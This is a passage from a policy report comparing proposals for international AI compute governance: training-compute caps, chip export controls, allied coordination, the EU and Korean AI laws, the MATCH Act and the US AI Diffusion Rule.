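| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
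| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts far below the current frontier. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the maximum permitted compute, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much through further training.

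Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site under constant monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Training on 16 H100s, the most an owner could run unmonitored, would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

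Better algorithms would gradually undo these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ do now, which is not far short of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to track through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

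The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council in which each had a veto. Other countries could join the agreement, and some might later join the Council. Taiwan's status is a difficulty because the agreement would depend on monitoring TSMC. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Countries that stayed out could expect members to refuse them AI chips. Members could also impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

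A halt of this kind needs China to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, close to the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI found. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed size. An international council, convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN, would list the controlled chips and sort buyers into classes. National export agencies would still issue licences, but each buyer would have a quota. Another quota would limit global chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits the production of controlled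 drugs. Chips could also stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed their licence.

The plan sets no cap, but it mentions two from other proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. About 101,000 H100s would reach that speed, and running at 40% of it, they would complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in three days. A limit on cluster size would therefore not by itself enforce the limit on training, so regulators would still have to know what the chips were doing.

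Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that a developer could split a forbidden training run into smaller pieces. They cite Google DeepMind research in which groups of chips trained a model together over connections about a hundred times slower than previously needed. A training cap without China would also share a weakness they see in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body through which 42 states, not including China, coordinate export controls.

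### What would become of the present controls

| Plan | Duties at home | What members get | What outsiders lose | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules for dangerous frontier models | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Frontier chips, cloud computing and high-risk models | Central experts and other members |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Notice, risk assessment and testing for the largest training runs | Large chip orders and help with using AI | Large chip orders | An International AI Agency |
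| Certification | Licences for large models, developers and data centres | Trade in AI products and possibly chips | Sales of AI products to members and possibly chips | An international organisation for states, and states for companies |
| Pause button | A cap on training runs, to be agreed | Chips up to a quota | Chips | An international body and national regulators |
| Superintelligence draft | No large training runs, and limits on research | Chips for permitted uses | AI chips and the equipment to make them | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body |

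O'Keefe proposes building directly on the American controls. Allies would turn their informal cooperation into an organisation that at first resembled CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. The organisation would have procedures to restrain its most powerful members and would extend the controls to cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

Belfield would also keep and strengthen the controls, but countries could escape them by complying with the agreement. The agreement needs active support from only five chip-producing economies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expected the International AI Agency to consist of US allies, probably without China, but argued that even China would gain a route to advanced chips that it lacked in 2024. This advantage is smaller now that the United States reviews sales of H200-class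 chips to China case by case.

Certification would change existing chip controls the least. Trager and colleagues say a country would need certification to buy chips, but that certification would probably not be enough. The United States could therefore still refuse to sell to China even if the International AI Organization certified it. The pause button would replace American judgement about each buyer with shared rules and quotas, although national agencies would still handle the applications.

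The superintelligence draft would reverse American policy by presuming approval for sales of AI chips between members, so China could expect to buy Nvidia's best chips. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of everyone on the Executive Council. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of lithography machines to Shanghai, but China could also block sales to a factory in Arizona.

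### An order for 100,000 chips

Suppose a company in Brazil, a middle-income country, orders 100,000 H100s for one data centre. The chips would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price, and at 40% of their peak speed they could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in 11 days. The company would now need an American licence, because the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access extended the licence requirement to Brazil.

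Under Chips for Peace, Brazil would have to join, regulate frontier models at home, and accept inspections and reviews by other members. The company could then buy its chips, and Brazil could also ask for subsidised access to foreign models. If the other members later expelled Brazil, it would presumably keep the 100,000 chips but get no replacements.

The Secure Chips Agreement would bar suppliers from filling the order until the International AI Agency found Brazil compliant, even if Brazil had good relations with Washington. The data centre could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so Brazil would need a working system for assessing such runs in advance.

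Certification would put more of the work on Brazil's own regulator. The data centre would be 100 times the 1,000-chip threshold, and Brazil would have to license both its operator and the developers who used it. If the regulator lacked expertise, the international organisation could monitor the companies on its behalf. Even if Brazil rewrote its laws and won certification, the United States could still refuse the export for another reason.

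Under the figures mentioned for the pause button, the data centre's peak speed would be 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 1% below the limit. The company might still get fewer chips than it wanted, depending on its class and on world production. Latecomers would do badly if the council based quotas on past purchases, because a few American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

Under the superintelligence draft, Brazil could buy the chips fairly easily once it had joined. It would give 14 days' notice of the delivery and wait for the technical body to approve it. The restrictions would apply to how the company used the chips. It could run existing models for Brazilian hospitals and banks, but it could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which the cluster would reach in seven hours. Training runs above 10²² operations, which the cluster would pass in little more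 than four minutes, would need the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector. These terms might suit a government that wanted better public services, but not one that hoped to build a rival to OpenAI.

### Conceded weaknesses and outside criticism

O'Keefe acknowledges an obvious flaw in the nuclear comparison, which is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country denied such uranium loses little besides a route to the bomb, but one denied AI chips would also struggle to run models for its schools, hospitals and businesses. Expulsion would therefore be a severe punishment, and members might hesitate to use it in a dispute over testing standards. Belfield describes the restriction as narrow because the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. That comparison includes the cheap chips in household appliances, so it is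 a poor measure of how much losing the restricted chips would harm an economy.

The five recognised nuclear powers also had a common interest in stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues see no such shared interest among the leading AI powers, some of which might use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets. The IAEA's inspections under the NPT check states without nuclear weapons, but an AI safety agreement would have to bind the countries with the most advanced models.

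Those countries might exempt their own programmes. Trager and colleagues leave out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they think rules for civilian AI are easier to agree on. O'Keefe admits that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development. Governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects, and they may go easy on companies they see as national champions. The superintelligence draft covers governments and armed forces but allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which Scher and colleagues concede could look unfair.

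Funding is uncertain too. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have persistently struggled with it, and he cannot assure readers that governments would be more generous this time. Scher and colleagues would have the members of the Executive Council pay, at first the United States and China. Since the Council would adopt the budget by consensus, either country could leave the inspectors short of money by blocking it.

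Belfield argues that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations, contrary to some critics of an "IAEA for AI" who have called the original agency a failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. A similar record would be respectable for an agreement meant to slow the spread of dangerous models, but by Scher and colleagues' reasoning it would be a disaster, because they consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

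Other critics argued against Belfield that governments disagreed about the dangers of AI, and that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. He expected safety institutes to reduce the disagreement by testing models, and he pointed to the huge data centres that frontier training requires. This answers the second objection well for training, but not for models whose weights a developer has already released. Belfield also assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute, and he accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that.

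He concedes that withholding chips encourages smuggling, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to prove themselves. In 2024 he thought there was relatively little smuggling. ChinaTalk later estimated that smuggled chips supply about a sixth of China's compute, which makes his view hard to maintain.

*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment published on JOLT Digest, a Harvard law site, supports Chips for Peace but asks what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology. It says poorer countries might give nothing in return, or even use the technology against America and its allies. O'Keefe had already partly answered this in his article, arguing that a credible offer of shared prosperity would compete with China's development programmes. The comment also warns that countries left out might develop their own chips and form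 a rival bloc, and recommends admitting those that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open, but accepts that the agreement would be seriously weakened without China if its chip industry succeeds.

The superintelligence draft faces a more basic obstacle, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge: neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. But waiting would probably make an agreement harder to enforce. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an agreement signed now would probably also have to control what finished models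 do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

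## Whether the allied coalition would accept conditions on itself

The plans for a chip-based agreement depend on the governments that control chip production. America's four main supply-chain partners (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) already help keep advanced chips, or the machines that make them, from China. They do this in different ways, and they cooperate partly because American law leaves them little choice.

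### What the allies control

The October 2022 US rules stopped American companies from equipping China's most advanced chip factories, but foreign competitors could still supply them. Washington therefore negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the three reportedly reached a deal in early 2023, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. The Netherlands then required licences for more types of equipment, using an EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan required licences for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law.

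| Ally | Main role in the supply chain | Its own controls | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | Licences for advanced chip-making equipment since September 2023 | Servicing of machines already in China |
| Japan | Chip-making equipment and chemicals | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 | Servicing, and a presumption of denial |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Limits on transferring industrial technology | Chip controls like the American ones |
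| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | Limits on helping China's chip industry; Huawei and SMIC on a restricted list since June 2025 | Re-exports from other countries |

These controls are narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese would not restrict their citizens' work in advanced Chinese chip factories or name particular Chinese customers. Both countries still let their companies service equipment in those factories, even if the same machine would now need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

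The Dutch and Japanese governments also moved slowly, announcing their controls in March 2023 but not enforcing them until July and September. China imported $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. If countries adopted safety rules at different times, developers could likewise rush to buy chips or start large training runs before the rules took effect.

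No ally has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so their controls may not cover goods made abroad. When Japan tightened controls on chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries inside South Korea. An AI developer could similarly train its model through a subsidiary in a country without safety rules.

American law fills many of these gaps whether or not an ally agrees. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to foreign chip-making equipment that contains any American-origin chip. BIS counts chips made with American machines as American, which in effect includes every chip on earth, according to CSIS. The same update restricted high-bandwidth memory even when a South Korean company makes it and ships it from Korea. BIS left open the possibility of an exemption if South Korea adopts equivalent controls.

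Washington has also made concessions. The Biden administration gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers to supply their own factories in China. But *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War and current export controls, cites an interview with a former official in that administration, who said the Netherlands had agreed to its controls only "under significant duress". The coalition's record therefore shows that allies will refuse some sales under American pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept American safety conditions at home.

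### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement did not carry the chip controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is the existing international body for such controls. Its members maintain a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about exports. Each member decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list requires every member's consent. Members usually get one opportunity a year to do so, and the process can take up to three years. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list, so a new control aimed at its partner China had little chance of being adopted. Members also agreed in the founding document not to direct the arrangement against any state or group of states. The United States therefore acted alone and then approached the allies it needed most. Some like-minded members now coordinate controls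 without Russia, an informal practice known as "Wassenaar minus one".

Wassenaar's rule against targeting particular states would suit a safety regime, which is supposed to treat all countries alike, but its consensus requirement would let Russia block any change to a testing standard. Wassenaar also has no inspectors and does not require its members to restrict anything. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has used the members' exchange of information to gather intelligence, which gives some support to Trager and colleagues' fear that inspections would expose developers' secrets.

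The Dutch and Japanese governments can control goods outside the Wassenaar list, as their 2023 controls show, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from spring 2026, argues that they cannot. The commentary's warning that a binding new agreement would need extensive work by their legislatures is more plausible.

### Lessons from CoCom

The Cold War had a tighter body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies created in 1949 and closed in 1994. Its members, eventually 17 countries, met regularly in Paris to agree on which technologies to deny the Soviet bloc. They never formalized it in a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

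CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless draw three discouraging lessons from CoCom: control lists grow and enforcement weakens, the target still gets the technology, and the partners quarrel.

CoCom's members meant to control only goods of military importance, but civilian and military technology overlapped. American officials began to restrict manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and politicians blamed them for any export that later helped the Soviet army. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The United States also used the controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated actions, such as the trial of a dissident. During the 1970s, when relations with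 Moscow improved, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The present controls have grown in a similar way. They covered chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, were extended to dozens more countries in 2023, and added high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

Safety conditions could make this growth worse. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a regime that started with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ within two years to keep covering equally capable models. Each reduction would bring in smaller companies and more countries. But a regime that bound American developers would give Washington a reason to keep its rules narrow, since every extension would burden some of America's most valuable companies. Published safety criteria would also make it harder to withhold chips over an unrelated dispute.

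The Soviet Union got much of what CoCom tried to deny it. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that in about a decade, Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years. In the best-known breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

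Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy held back Soviet progress more than export controls did, because its factories had little incentive to adopt and spread new technology. Chinese companies are much better at doing so, so the same amount of leaked technology would help China more.

Safety conditions would ease part of this problem by weakening the motive for smuggling, but companies would still be tempted to break the rules for fear of losing business to a competitor, as Toshiba was. A developer that held back a model for testing would lose customers to any competitor that skipped the tests, and might then skip them too. Inspectors would have to catch such breaches quickly, unlike the American analysts who noticed the quieter propellers only in 1987, when the submarines already had them.

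The worst quarrel among CoCom's partners began in 1981, when Poland's government declared martial law. The United States, already angry that its European allies were building a pipeline with the Soviet Union, extended its sanctions to foreign companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of the United States, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

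Conditions for cooperation were better under CoCom during the Cold War. The Soviet army directly threatened Western Europe, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no such threat from China. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom also applied each decision to all members at once, while the United States now negotiates with one government at a time.

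A safety regime open to any country that met its conditions, including China, could avoid much of this conflict, because allies would not have to give up the Chinese market. Lind and Mastanduno oppose creating a new CoCom partly because it would force governments to choose between Washington and Beijing, which this regime would not do. But if China refused inspections, the members would have to deny it chips, and their companies would lose the same sales as before.

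### From suppliers to subjects of inspection

Denying chips to China requires allies to act only as suppliers. When ASML applies to ship a machine, a Dutch official considers the machine, the buyer and the destination. The Netherlands loses sales and risks Chinese retaliation, but it does not have to admit foreign inspectors or make Dutch companies explain how they train models.

Under conditional access, the same government would have to register large stocks of chips on its own territory, supervise training runs and show other members that it was doing so properly. ASML and Tokyo Electron do not train frontier models, so these duties would instead fall mostly on cloud companies, AI developers such as Mistral in France, and perhaps public research centres with large computers. Europe already has more than 3,000 data centres, according to CSIS, and the European Commission planned in 2026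 to triple the bloc's capacity within seven years. Most of the existing sites are probably too small to matter to a safety regime, but that growth would produce more that are large enough.

Unlike export controls, inspections would also give a government in The Hague or Seoul evidence about models that its citizens use but that it cannot examine on its own. The inspections would fall mainly on the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. If Washington exempted those companies, allied governments would have little reason to accept inspections at home.

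The European Union has a further difficulty because EU institutions can regulate AI models across the bloc, but member states issue export licences. If a French developer failed a safety test, Brussels could penalise it under AI law, but the Netherlands would decide whether to withhold ASML's machines from a chip factory that supplied the developer. Neither Brussels nor the Netherlands controls the developer's purchases of Nvidia chips, which depend on the United States. A European safety regime that used chip supply as a penalty would have to coordinate all three authorities.

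### What allied AI laws already require

Some allies have already accepted safety duties for large models, although they didn't write them as conditions on chip supply. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Both use training compute to identify the models that need the most scrutiny:

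| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria |
| Main safety duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to manage incidents |
| Supervisor | European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT |
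| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Exemption | Military, defence and national security uses | Defence and national security uses |

A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach the EU threshold in about six days and the Korean threshold in about 58 days. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds. A developer that repeated that training run and offered the model in Europe would presumptively be subject to the EU's extra duties, but would not reach Korea's threshold.

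The EU law is the stronger starting point. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply and includes safety reports to the Commission. Meta refused to sign. American developers will therefore accept some foreign safety conditions in return for access to a large market.

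Korea's fine is too small to influence a frontier developer, but officials could build on the country's requirement to assess risks. Japan's 2025 AI law only asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines.

The EU and South Korean laws overlap enough for a modest common standard, under which the two governments could agree on a threshold, accept the same risk assessment and tell each other about serious incidents. The certification plan would require a licence before training begins, but neither law does, and neither lets the other's inspectors into a data centre. The EU's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so a developer could avoid them by training a dangerous model elsewhere and using it only internally. National-security exemptions would leave out government projects.

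These laws suggest that Europe and South Korea object less to safety duties as such than Washington might fear. But they wrote these duties themselves and can amend them, so the laws don't show whether they would accept conditions drafted in Washington.

### The MATCH Act and allied trust

The current dispute over chip-making equipment shows how allies react when Washington tries to set their policy. The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to any of their equipment that contains American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, which supports the bill.

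Congress may soon pass the measure. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators had softened this to a requirement for American permission.

ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025, and the MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The article predates the bill's softer terms.

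The Dutch also object to having their policy decided for them. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it" (Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026)). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers a few days later. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination on an equal footing (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in reporting Western disagreements, but European outlets describe the same opposition. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has since announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister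 Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Supporters of the bill think pressure makes allies act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that a deadline in law makes the threat of unilateral controls credible, and so gives diplomacy a better chance. The Dutch controls support this argument somewhat, since the Netherlands imposed them under duress and they did restrict sales. A president would also find a statute harder to reverse than a BIS rule.

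Washington's reversals have also been a problem. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of American chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in exchange for China relaxing its controls on critical minerals. In January 2026 it let Nvidia apply to sell the more powerful H200 there. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should stop servicing old machines in China while Nvidia may apply to sell new chips. Allies would also wonder whether Washington might trade away a safety condition in its next negotiation with Beijing.

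An American rule that did not last has already helped draw the Netherlands into a dispute with China. The rule covered affiliates of listed companies, and BIS suspended it in November 2025. According to CSIS, pressure from the rule helped lead the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico.

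Repairing trust takes experienced negotiators, and BIS has lost many of them. By spring 2026 the agency had also restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and reduced contact with foreign governments. A safety agreement would need more negotiation than the equipment controls did, because officials would have to agree on testing methods and inspection rights as well as a list of machines.

### Whether dependence keeps allies aligned

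Allies may stay in the coalition even if they resent it, because they depend on American equipment, design software and AI chips. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) makes a more hopeful version of this argument, that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud services and models would find switching expensive for decades. The essay cites Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Fifteen countries, including Israel and Qatar, had signed its declaration by June 2026. The essay warns that treating partners as vassals would cause a backlash.

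So far, dependence has kept the coalition together. South Korean firms have cut sales of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, even though South Korea's government has not passed similar ones. Dutch and EU leaders are opposing the MATCH Act through parliament, diplomacy and appeals to Congress, but have not abandoned their own controls.

But companies can reduce their dependence over time. After the United States tightened export rules on satellites, foreign manufacturers designed American parts out of their products, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Designing American parts out of chip-making equipment would be much harder and would probably take longer. The United States also depends on its allies, because it cannot quickly replace ASML's machines, TSMC's factories or Korean memory. The European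 Commission is already considering retaliation if the MATCH Act passes, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

Allied dependence on American technology is also less useful for enforcing safety conditions than for blocking exports. Washington can threaten a toolmaker with the loss of American parts and then check whether its machines reach China. A safety regime needs allied officials to look for undeclared training runs, question their own national champions and report unwelcome results. A government that joined only to keep its chip supply could pass the required laws but appoint too few inspectors to find much.

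## Worldwide and targeted licensing: the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule of November 2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, including allies. The rule also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the control list for the first time. It has come closer than any other rule to a worldwide licensing system for compute. BIS never enforced it, and in November 2026 replaced it with narrower restrictions aimed mainly at Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries.

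### Three groups of countries

The rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three groups. The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Sellers could supply chips to companies from these countries without a licence if the buyer signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough compute to train a model above the rule's threshold for weights. BIS chose countries that had measures against diversion and whose firms it thought would use AI to advance interests they shared with the United States.

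For China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries, the rule kept the existing presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group of about 120, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and Malaysia. Chips could reach these countries by four main routes:

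| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved national operator | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027, per company and country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |
| Approved universal operator | 7% of the company's own AI compute in any one country, and 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

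A company placing a small order would certify that it was within the annual limit, and the seller would notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. A government could double its cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users", buyers that BIS has vetted so that sellers don't need a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to accept security conditions at their data centres and disclose business with governments or armed forces in embargoed countries. BIS set the limits for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. The universal form of the status was open only to companies from the favoured group. It suited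 the big American cloud providers, which could use it to build in most of the world after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. An American company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security intended the country caps to let buyers develop any model short of the frontier, but the caps were looser than that purpose required. A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s in one place could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for dangerous models, in about two months. A company with 1,700 H100s would have needed nearly five years.

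### The control on closed model weights

The new control list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Anyone sending such weights abroad needed a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to destinations outside the favoured group. An exception let companies from the favoured group keep weights anywhere except the embargoed countries if they took specified security measures. The rule placed no new limits on access through apps and programming interfaces, so customers elsewhere could still use the models over the internet.

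The control also covered foreign models, because a new version of the foreign direct product rule put weights trained abroad on controlled chips under American jurisdiction. A Malaysian company that trained a model above the threshold on controlled Nvidia chips in Kuala Lumpur would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Indonesia.

BIS exempted published model weights from the control. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for now the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model worse than one they could download. The best open models are currently only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the control would soon have stopped covering a new closed model.

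The fixed threshold would also have weakened over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that CNAS cites, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a January 2025 model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using less than a fifth as many.

### Which conditions served safety

Some of the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the rule would suit a safety regime. It warned that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and cited a presidential memorandum on the harm that poorly protected systems could cause "even without malicious intent". BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Protecting weights from theft serves these aims whoever the thief is, because someone who has the weights can more easily remove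 the safeguards that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

But the rule didn't require any developer to test a model, report the results or hold back a dangerous one. It gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main tester of advanced models, a role in judging whether a closed model was weaker than the best open one, but no say in whether either was safe. An American company could train any model at home, and the control applied only if the weights left the country.

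Other conditions were meant to deny access to chips. They included the treatment of embargoed countries, tests of where a buyer's parent company was headquartered, and promises not to resell or rent out chips. The country caps also limited how much hardware a smuggler could divert through any one country.

The limits on where cloud companies could build had more to do with keeping the United States ahead in technology. BIS cited the passage in ECRA that treats technological leadership as part of national security. There is also a security argument for restricting location, since a government can seize a data centre on its own territory. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the 25% limit and the security conditions dealt with most of that risk, and that the 7% limit would have added little.

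Carnegie described the whole rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, selling it, and using it as leverage over other governments. This helps explain why the rule could require an Indian company to secure its data centre well and still limit it to a smaller cluster than an American company could build in the United States, however good the Indian company's security was.

### Objections and the end of the rule

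India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, which also excluded Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. The rule divided the European Union, favouring Germany but not Poland, and didn't say how a country could join the group. American companies objected to losing sales. Oracle, a large software and cloud company, wanted the United States to "flood the zone" with its products.

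The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep a tiered system but argued that the small-order limit was too generous, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and buy 1,700 H100s a year through each. It suggested a limit of 300 that would double every year for three years as chips improved. It thought India would soon hit its cap and should get a larger one. It also warned against replacing the worldwide system with restrictions on individual smuggling hotspots, since smugglers would move elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America.

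Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's terms, and by then the Trump administration was in office. Shortly before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised to repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In the same week, BIS published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which explains to companies how to recognise illegal diversion schemes.

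The formal repeal took another 18 months. Until then, the rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, and exporters had no replacement to follow. In June 2026 BIS had to clarify that it was still enforcing the older licence requirement for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they took delivery (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

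BIS never ran the system, so there is no evidence on whether its caps and data-centre approvals would have worked. The objections to it do give some indication of what a safety regime would face. Equal conditions for every country would address India's complaint about its rank, but not Oracle's complaint about sales. They would probably add to Oracle's complaint, because they would also impose obligations on American companies at home.

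### The rule of November 2026

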